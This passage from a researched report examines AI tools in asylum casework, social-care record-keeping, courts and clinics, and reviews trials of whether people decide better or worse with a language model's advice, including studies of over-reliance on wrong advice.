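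The legal opinion concludes that failing to tell claimants about the tools is probably unlawful, and that a decision based on a summary that left out relevant evidence would be open to challenge. It was written for a campaigning organisation, and no court had ruled on the tools when the opinion was published.

### What happened after the rollout

The summarisation tool went live on 27 April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published that October, draws on parliamentary answers, ministers' letters and freedom of information requests. It reports that both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, although Illingworth found no published government document that names the model.

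Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. They passed 139 and failed 45 (22%). The published figures do not explain the other 19. Of 56 summaries that went to a second review, 30 failed again, which is 15% of the original sample. The Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), a news service for immigration lawyers, points out in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* that both figures are well above the 9% from the pilot.

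The results are not directly comparable with the pilot's, because the definition of failure appears to have changed. In the pilot, a summary could fail because information was missing. Under the rules Illingworth quotes from a Home Office disclosure, a summary now fails if the specialist finds it no use for getting oriented in the case, or scores it two or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, meaning whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. The share of summaries with a serious omission could therefore be higher than 22%.

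Open Rights Group puts the share of summaries checked at 0.3%. Illingworth explains that this figure is based on the roughly 17,500 asylum cases the Home Office handles a month, or about 70,000 over four months. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. If it produced fewer than 70,000, the specialists checked a larger share.

Although specialists checked only about 0.3% of the summaries, the 203 they checked are enough for a rough estimate of the overall failure rate if they picked them at random. That is far too few to show whether the tool does worse for Eritreans than for Iranians. In the pilot, specialists removed the bad summaries before anyone could use them, but now nearly all summaries reach the caseworker unchecked. If the 15% failure rate and the 0.3% checking rate are about right, about 150 of every 1,000 summaries are unfit for use, and specialists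 check about three of the 1,000.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. They probably do not notice the faults or do not bother to report them. They may instead rarely see a summary bad enough to report, but that is hard to reconcile with the specialists' results. The search tool gets even less scrutiny. Norris told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing it, but according to EIN his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped.

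There is also no sign yet of faster decisions across the system. EIN reports Open Rights Group's calculation that the monthly number of initial decisions from April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases also affect these figures, so they do not show that the tool slowed anything down, but they make it hard to infer from 23 minutes saved on one step that claimants will get an answer sooner.

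Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, which were still in use as of late October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the ministry said the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information, and promised to publish updated evaluations. The independent borders inspector had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections.

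### Transcription in social work

Social workers use models to write up conversations they have taken part in. The software records a visit or meeting, transcribes it and drafts the official document. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a study of these tools, *Scribe and Prejudice*, in February 2026. The study draws on 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Most of the interviewees were social workers, and the rest were managers and outside experts, according to the institute's Oliver Bruff in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care.

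Most of the people they interviewed liked the tools. Some had halved the time they spent writing documents, and others saved two or three minutes here and there. A few were working something like normal hours for the first time in years. Interviewees also felt more present in meetings, because they could look at the family instead of a laptop. At the same webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, described a pilot in which staff saved up to nine hours a week on administration. These are mostly people's own estimates, but they all suggest that the tools save time, which social workers need. According to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article by one of the institute's directors, social workers spend about 20% of their working week face to face with the people they support.

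The errors ranged from gibberish in place of names to reports of suicidal thoughts the person had never expressed. In a parent's file, a false report like that could affect decisions about their children years later. The social workers had caught these errors, but an interview study cannot show how many they missed or how often the tools make such mistakes.

Some interviewees spent a few minutes checking a document and others spent hours. Parker thinks it is unclear how much checking is enough. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the report's finding that social workers "assume full responsibility" for the tools. Morgan's council requires staff to edit every note before it goes on file. This rule is clearer than many, but it does not guarantee that they edit well.

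A social worker has a large advantage over an asylum caseworker reading a transcript of someone else's interview, because she heard the conversation herself. If the draft leaves out a child's remark about a bruise, she can remember it and notice the omission. But her memory fades, so a check the same afternoon is more useful than one at the end of the month. The next social worker on the case, or a judge in the family court, has only the document. If someone later uses a model to summarise the whole file, anything missing from that document will also be missing from the new summary.

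Checking also takes up some of the time the tools save. One team leader told the researchers that managers might eventually respond to the savings by increasing caseloads or shortening appointments. Parker argues that councils should protect time for review and count it when they work out whether a tool is worth buying. Otherwise the most careful social workers will appear to benefit least from the tools.

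Even a careful author would miss some faults, such as Parker's example of a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries. Each summary might look reasonable on its own. The bias appears only when somebody compares many summaries, ideally of the same notes with the person's sex changed, and no individual social worker is in a position to do that.

None of this shows that model-written records are worse than the ones they replace. Parker acknowledges that they may be as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes, or better. People also leave things out, especially when they write up a visit from memory late in the evening. Finding out which is better would require comparing both kinds of record with recordings of the same visits, and Parker reports that public servants have no independent, systematic evaluations of the tools.

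### Fabricated material in courts and tribunals

In the best-documented failures in courts, models add material, especially citations of cases that do not exist. Fake citations are much easier to detect than omissions because anyone can look them up, but some have still appeared in judges' own rulings.

In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors in them. Neals's opinion, in a lawsuit by investors against a drug company, contained quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited. Wingate's order, which paused a state law on diversity programmes in schools, named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley made public that October, the judges said that an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT and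 a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity. Both said the errors got through because the drafts were issued before the usual review.

Fabricated citations can also pass from one side's lawyer into a court's order. In June 2025, Georgia's appeals court threw out a trial judge's order in the divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam* because the order relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the judge had signed it.

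Asylum authorities have made similar mistakes, although it is less certain that models caused them. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use* describes the case of a Moroccan woman who had fled with her child after years of domestic abuse. The Home Office refused her claim, citing a country policy note from July 2021 as evidence that Morocco would protect her. The judge at the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, could find no such note. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canada's Federal Court found an adjudicator had relied on a non-existent citation when stripping a man of his refugee status. People also misremember references and copy them wrongly, so a phantom citation alone does not prove that anyone used a model.

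In both cases the claimant could expose the error because the false reference appeared in the written reasons. If a model summary had instead left out a relevant policy note, the refusal letter would have contained no false reference for the claimant to look up.

Fabrications are far more common in what lawyers and litigants submit. Grierson (2025) reported in the *Guardian* on a barrister who represented two Honduran sisters seeking asylum from a criminal gang. He had used software similar to ChatGPT for research and cited cases that the tribunal judge called "entirely fictitious" or "wholly irrelevant". The judge also found that he had tried to hide it. The Upper Tribunal's 2026 ruling in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* also concerned lawyers who had submitted false citations. It sets out lawyers' duties to check every authority and supervise the people who work for them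 (EIN, *Upper Tribunal issues further stern warning for immigration practitioners on AI misuse*, 2026).

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions from around the world in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It passed 500 entries in November 2025. That is a minimum, because a case is included only if someone notices the fabrication and a judge writes about it. The number also depends on how hard opponents and judges look for fabrications, so its growth does not by itself show that lawyers are becoming more careless.

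## Do people decide better with a model's help?

To learn whether models make decisions better or worse overall, researchers compare people who have a model with people who do not, and sometimes with the model working alone. A list of failures cannot answer this question, because judges and caseworkers also make mistakes without models. The results for the same tool can depend on the comparison. For example, people who have the model may decide better than people without it but worse than the model alone.

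### Three comparisons

Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 70 of 100 cases correctly, a model working alone gets 85, and the doctor using the model gets 78. With the model, the doctor gets eight more cases right than before, but seven fewer than the model gets alone. A hospital that must have a doctor sign every diagnosis will care mostly about the improvement over the doctor alone, and can fairly call the tool a success. The comparison with the model alone matters to someone asking whether the doctor should have the final say.

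The third comparison compares the pair with whichever of the two does better alone. In this example the model does better, so the result is the same as in the second comparison. The two comparisons differ when the person is stronger. If the doctor alone gets 90, the model 70 and the pair 85, the pair does better than the model but worse than the doctor alone. Researchers call a gain over the person alone "augmentation", and a gain over the better of the two "synergy" or "complementarity".

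Augmentation is much easier than beating the model. A doctor who is right less often than the model can improve just by copying some of its answers. To beat the model, she also has to recognise which of its answers are wrong. Participants in the used-car study were bad at spotting the model's errors and scored below it.

How much a doctor could gain from a model's help depends on whether the two fail on the same cases. If the doctor were right 70% of the time, the model 85%, and their errors were independent, at least one of them would be right in 95.5% of cases (1 − 0.30 × 0.15). If the model failed only where the doctor also failed, choosing between their answers could not beat 85%. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) builds a mathematical model from the correlation between the two sets of errors and from how well each side's confidence tracks whether it is right. A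 pair could even exceed 95.5%, because they can settle on an answer that neither proposed at first, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out.

### Doctors working on written cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial, run at the end of 2023, that prompted several follow-ups. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases described real patients and had never been made public, so they should not have been in GPT-4's training data. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, while the other half had only the usual resources. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely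 one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing which group the doctor was in.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

That last figure comes from three runs over six cases, and the model's lead over the doctors without it could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had also refined their prompt, whereas 14 of the 50 doctors had used a language model at most once. The scoring covered written reasoning, so a doctor who reached the right diagnosis but noted fewer findings lost points. Clinicians had already examined the patients and selected the relevant facts, which is a large part of diagnosis. The doctors who had the model may have asked it poor questions, stuck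 to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion* notes that the trial did not test these explanations.

The same group then studied decisions about what to do next, such as whether to biopsy a lung nodule at once or keep watching it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), 92 doctors answered questions on up to five cases, and graders scored their answers against checklists written by experts. Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and doctors without it 35.7%, a gain of 6.5 points after adjustment. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it, though the confidence interval for that comparison is wide.

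The checklists included every answer that the experts thought reasonable, so these scores should not be read as pass or fail grades. Wrong answers lost no points, which favours long answers like those that language models write. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Goh and colleagues suggest that the exchange with the model made them stop and consider the patient's circumstances. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, cautions that the two trials' results may differ because of the task, the information supplied, the scoring or the way doctors used the model.

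Later trials point to a small average gain. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) summarises a review in which Tretow, Ergon and colleagues pooled 42 studies of doctors diagnosing with and without a language model. They estimated a gain of 0.22 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor with a model would rank at about the 59th percentile of doctors without one. Most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated settings.

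Results vary widely around the average, even within one specialty. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of the students' leading diagnoses were right with a model and 32.4% without. For one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model chose the right diagnosis and none of the others did. The ALLIANCE trial gave 82 doctors complex rheumatology cases and let them consult either Prof. Valmed, a certified decision support system, or ordinary search tools. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the system and from 23.3% to 35.0% with search. Doctors took 94 seconds per case with the system and 206 with search. The time saved may be worth having in a busy clinic, but accuracy improved about as much with search. The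 size of any gain in accuracy therefore depends on what the control group may use.

### A model in Kenyan clinics

Written cases leave out most of what makes clinical work difficult. The largest body of evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. The clinics use AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that checks notes as the officer types them. A green tick means it has found no problem, a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can ignore, and the officer must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose whom she would have sent home. A yellow alert prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital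 defect (Michigan Public, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026).

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers the tool's introduction in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. The paper's total is 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

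After a month of settling in, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors and 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. There was a lot of room for improvement, as these figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool.

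The raters saw only the written record, which is the main reason for caution. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make the same care look better. Two raters judging the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and ran it with Penda.

Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Their answers may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, since patients who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely than other patients to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%).

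A larger trial of patient outcomes followed immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research staff telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family doctors judged whether treatment had failed, for example because symptoms persisted or the clinic had missed a diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 (2.0%) in the group without it.

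NPR's report describes a 23% decrease in failures, which is hard to reconcile with those counts. The figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between clinics and clinicians. The adjustment is reasonable because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and under 9% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial does not establish whether the tool helped patients.

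Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that only advises. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The intermediate measures did improve. In the 2,000 visits the family doctors reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

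The tool probably improves what clinicians write and decide, but nobody has yet shown that patients recover better. Both studies used a 2024 model, chosen partly because it answered fast enough to be useful during a visit. A current model might do better, though clinicians would still have to enter the right details and act on the advice.

Neither study could show how the model would perform alone. AI Consult reads only what somebody has typed, so it cannot listen to a baby's heart. In three of the 12 patient safety reports filed during the 2025 study, the tool could not have helped, because the record lacked the necessary detail or the patient had left before care was complete.

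### Where members of the public lose the model's knowledge

Patients often consult a model without a clinician present. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), at the University of Oxford, studied this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. Some participants were given one of three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

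When the models were given the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

About half of the loss of knowledge in these conversations occurred before the model gave its advice, and about half afterwards. Many participants left out important symptoms, as patients do when they don't know which ones matter. Working from these partial accounts, the models named a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations. Participants then dropped many of the correct suggestions, which usually appeared alongside wrong ones. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described much the same symptoms of a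 brain haemorrhage, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

A chatbot that asks better questions might reduce the first loss. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered to 5,960 American adults on Google's health app, compared a chatbot with minimal instructions against two versions that led people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and users more often felt prepared. However, the study had no group without a model, and feeling prepared doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a clinic study in which supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety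 reasons. That study had no comparison group, so it provides little evidence about whether the chatbot helped patients.

### Results across many experiments

The pattern is similar outside medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

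Losses were concentrated in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, combinations did slightly better than either side alone (0.19). That gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Diagnosis from a list, asylum decisions and bail rulings resemble decision tasks.

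Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered even more. The combination outperformed both when people were better (0.46), but did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments in which people judged hotel reviews and identified birds, with AI advice that was equally accurate in both tasks.

| Task | Reported by | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
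|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Vaccaro and colleagues | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | Vaccaro and colleagues | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis | Goh and colleagues | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Patient management | Goh and colleagues | 35.7% | 43.7% | 43.0% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust an AI's advice. Someone who can barely recognise a fake review, for example, has little basis for rejecting the AI's answer. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly.

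Most of those experiments used older classifiers, which sort cases into categories. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers and 1,955 results as of October 2026. The gain over people alone was 0.53, and the loss against the better of people alone or AI alone was 0.35. Both are close to the earlier figures, although the studies are almost entirely different. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so individual entries may be wrong.

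Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so for more than nine in ten we can't tell whether the person improved on the model or held it back. The loss may also be somewhat overstated, because taking the higher of two noisy scores sets the benchmark a little too high. Results varied so much between experiments that neither average reliably predicts what will happen in a particular workplace. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), for example, people deciding how much stock to order with help from a language model did about 10% better than whichever of the two did better alone.

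If the pattern holds, stronger models will make it easier for people to do better with a model than without one (augmentation), but harder for the pair to do better than either would alone (synergy). A doctor has more to gain from a model that is right 95% of the time than from one that is right 75% of the time, but far fewer errors to correct.

### Does overriding a better model do harm?

Some people conclude from these results that human review makes decisions worse. They reason that if the model is right more often than the person, a person who overrides it will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) limits this claim to decision tasks with checkable answers where the AI is already stronger. On those tasks, it argues, people have repeatedly made decisions worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration to avoid this.

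The stark version of the argument is incomplete, because people do not override a model at random. Someone who is less accurate than the model overall can still improve the results by overriding it in the right cases. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor alone in 80, and she overrides the model ten times. If the model was right in three of those ten cases and she is right in six, the total rises to 93. If the model was right in seven and she is right in two, it falls to 85. The argument therefore needs evidence about the cases in which people override. The used-car study had such evidence, and overriding did more harm than good there.

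The argument also assumes that the person has no relevant information that the model lacks. This was close to true for Goh's written cases, where the doctor and the model had the same text. It is often false in a clinic, where the officer can see how ill a child looks and knows which drugs are in stock. One of Penda's clinicians complained that AI Consult flagged injections in red even after the notes showed that the patient was vomiting everything, and overriding such an alert is good practice. The argument further assumes that the model does better than the person on local cases, and a high score on American exam questions is weak evidence that it would do so in Nairobi.

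Agweyu and colleagues had their panel review 1,000 of Penda's red alerts from real care. The panel rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. The panel had rated only 82 alerts neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to good advice. This is strong evidence of under-reliance, although the panel was reading records and the officers had seen the patients.

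Korom and colleagues had run into the same problem a year earlier. In the first weeks of their study, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then fixed delays in the software, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. The 2026 trial offered no such incentives, which may be one reason officers ignored so much good advice.

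These results support getting clinicians to take good alerts seriously. They give much less support to removing the clinician, since someone still has to examine the patient and describe the findings, and Bean's participants show how badly this can go when that person has no medical training. A more promising option is to give the person and the AI the parts of the task each does better. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis tried this, too few to give a clear answer. In the 2026 update, combinations that divided the work this way did better than other combinations, relative both to people alone and to the better of the person and the AI, although those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

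## How often do people follow a model's wrong advice?

It is hard to tell from records of ordinary work how often people follow a model's wrong advice. Suppose a hospital's doctors reach the wrong diagnosis in 40% of the cases where the model was wrong and 10% of those where it was right. The model may have misled them, but models also tend to fail on hard cases, which doctors would get wrong more often even without advice. The hospital would also have to work out which of the model's answers were wrong, and for many patients nobody ever finds out.

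An error-injection trial avoids both problems. Researchers choose cases with known answers, write or edit the advice themselves, and randomly assign participants to see right or wrong advice about the same case. Apart from the advice, the groups differ only by chance, so a large enough difference in their results must be an effect of the advice.

If people get 80% of cases right with good advice and 50% with bad advice, the 30-point gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Separating the two requires a comparison group that gets no advice, which many trials lack. If the group without advice gets 70% right, good advice added 10 points and bad advice took away 20.

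### Weight of advice

Some decisions are estimates, and a person can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of a stroke at 10%, a model puts it at 30%, and she then revises her estimate to 15%. Her weight of advice is (15 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.25. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. The score measures only the advice's influence, so researchers can use it to identify over-reliance only if they know the advice was wrong.

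The formula can give extreme weights when the advice is close to the initial estimate. If the model had put the risk at 11%, the same revision from 10% to 15% would give a weight of 5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore drops cases where the gap was under five units, then sets any remaining ratio below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. As a result, someone who moved away from the advice counts as having ignored it.

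People may also change their minds on a second look, with or without advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by assigning advice at random. In the experiment, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then saw either an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one from GPT-4o. Afterwards 81% revised their choice, and those who moved towards the advice typically went about halfway. The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was 37% of the gap between the recommendations, and because of the random assignment, this can be attributed to the advice. Neither portfolio was wrong, but the choice of model changed how much risk people took, with no detectable improvement in the return they could expect for that risk.

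Other experiments have found much less influence. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses in three deliberately ambiguous cases. They then told the students that ChatGPT favoured the other diagnosis, and why. Students switched about 15% of the time, which gives an average weight of advice of 0.15, compared with 0.30 in earlier research on advice-taking. The comparison is not quite like for like, because students with only two options couldn't move partway towards the advice, so each answer scored either 0 or 1.

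Answering before they saw the model's advice may also have helped the students resist it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view.

### Doctors trained to check AI output

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an error-injection trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their usual resources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

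Half the physicians got ChatGPT's six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of them. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

The registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes a scoring scheme like the one in Goh's diagnostic trial, with points for the reasoning as well as the leading diagnosis. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which participants had seen the errors.

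| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These figures average over all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the planted errors did not affect scores on those three, the physicians scored about 62% for their leading diagnosis on the other three. That is about 29 points lower than colleagues with unaltered advice in the raw figures, and 37 points lower after adjustment.

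The loss was probably larger for the physicians who consulted ChatGPT. If 30% never consulted it, and the errors therefore did not affect them, the raw loss among the rest is about 41 points per wrong case.

The trial is good evidence that wrong advice misled trained physicians who were free to ignore it, but the size of the effect is less certain. With 22 people in each group, chance differences between the groups can affect the result a lot, and adjustment raised the difference in leading diagnoses from 14.4 points to 18.3. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of correct advice. It also had no group without training, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training made any difference. The same Lahore team has since used this design with ChatGPT-5.1 to test a nudge against over-reliance.

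The researchers planted the errors, so the trial measures how doctors respond to wrong advice, whatever model it comes from. It therefore matters less than usual that GPT-4o was already an old model by then.

An earlier experiment with radiologists found losses at least as large. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The system was a simulated image-reading tool, so the experiment provides little evidence about persuasive prose, but it suggests that wrong advice can mislead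 experts even without long explanations.

A model's own errors may mislead people in the same way. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked the possible diagnoses in a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. The study reports no planted errors. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the chatbot as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. Those whose accuracy changed apparently noticed the chatbot's influence but couldn't tell whether it had helped them.

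No control group took a second look without the chatbot, so the chatbot may not have caused some of these changes. The weakest students gained most, but people who do badly on a first attempt tend to do better on the next one anyway.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the advice

A doctor who follows a bad system may eventually notice from her patients' results that the system is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The only information about each patient was a label, supposedly from an AI system, that marked the patient as highly sensitive or not very sensitive to a new drug. The doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because both groups responded identically.

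In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones. Physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both groups, and their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

The physicians' own choices made the labels look accurate. Because more of the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug, about 19 of those 30 would recover at those treatment rates, compared with about 14 of the other 30. To discover that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare treated patients with each label, who recovered equally often. The labels also led to about five fewer recoveries among the other patients, who would have benefited from the drug.

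In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and about 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the less sensitive ones. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero. They had evidence that it didn't work in the less sensitive group, because each physician had on average treated about 11 of those patients and left 19 untreated, and the two sets recovered at the same rate.

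Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have been sensible to defer. They knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them the system was untested, and medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of their early decisions to treat, but a much weaker one of the ratings they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

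The experiments had no group without labels, so the AI may not have caused all of the physicians' mistakes. People often overrate useless treatments when most patients get better anyway. The difference of about 20 points between the two ratings in the second experiment is better evidence of the labels' effect, since the patients differed only in their labels. But saying that the labels came from an AI may have added little. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made the same mistakes with incorrect labels that were not presented as an AI's.

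### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did include people who had no advice. In their first experiment, they gave 359 people in a laboratory seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The answer is five cents, but many people think of ten.

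About two-thirds of the participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Participants without the chatbot got 45.8% of puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. These figures include participants with access whether or not they opened the chatbot. Access raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by about 14 when the advice was wrong.

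Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and the model's answer was wrong, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the model's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person hands over one step but keeps reasoning about the problem.

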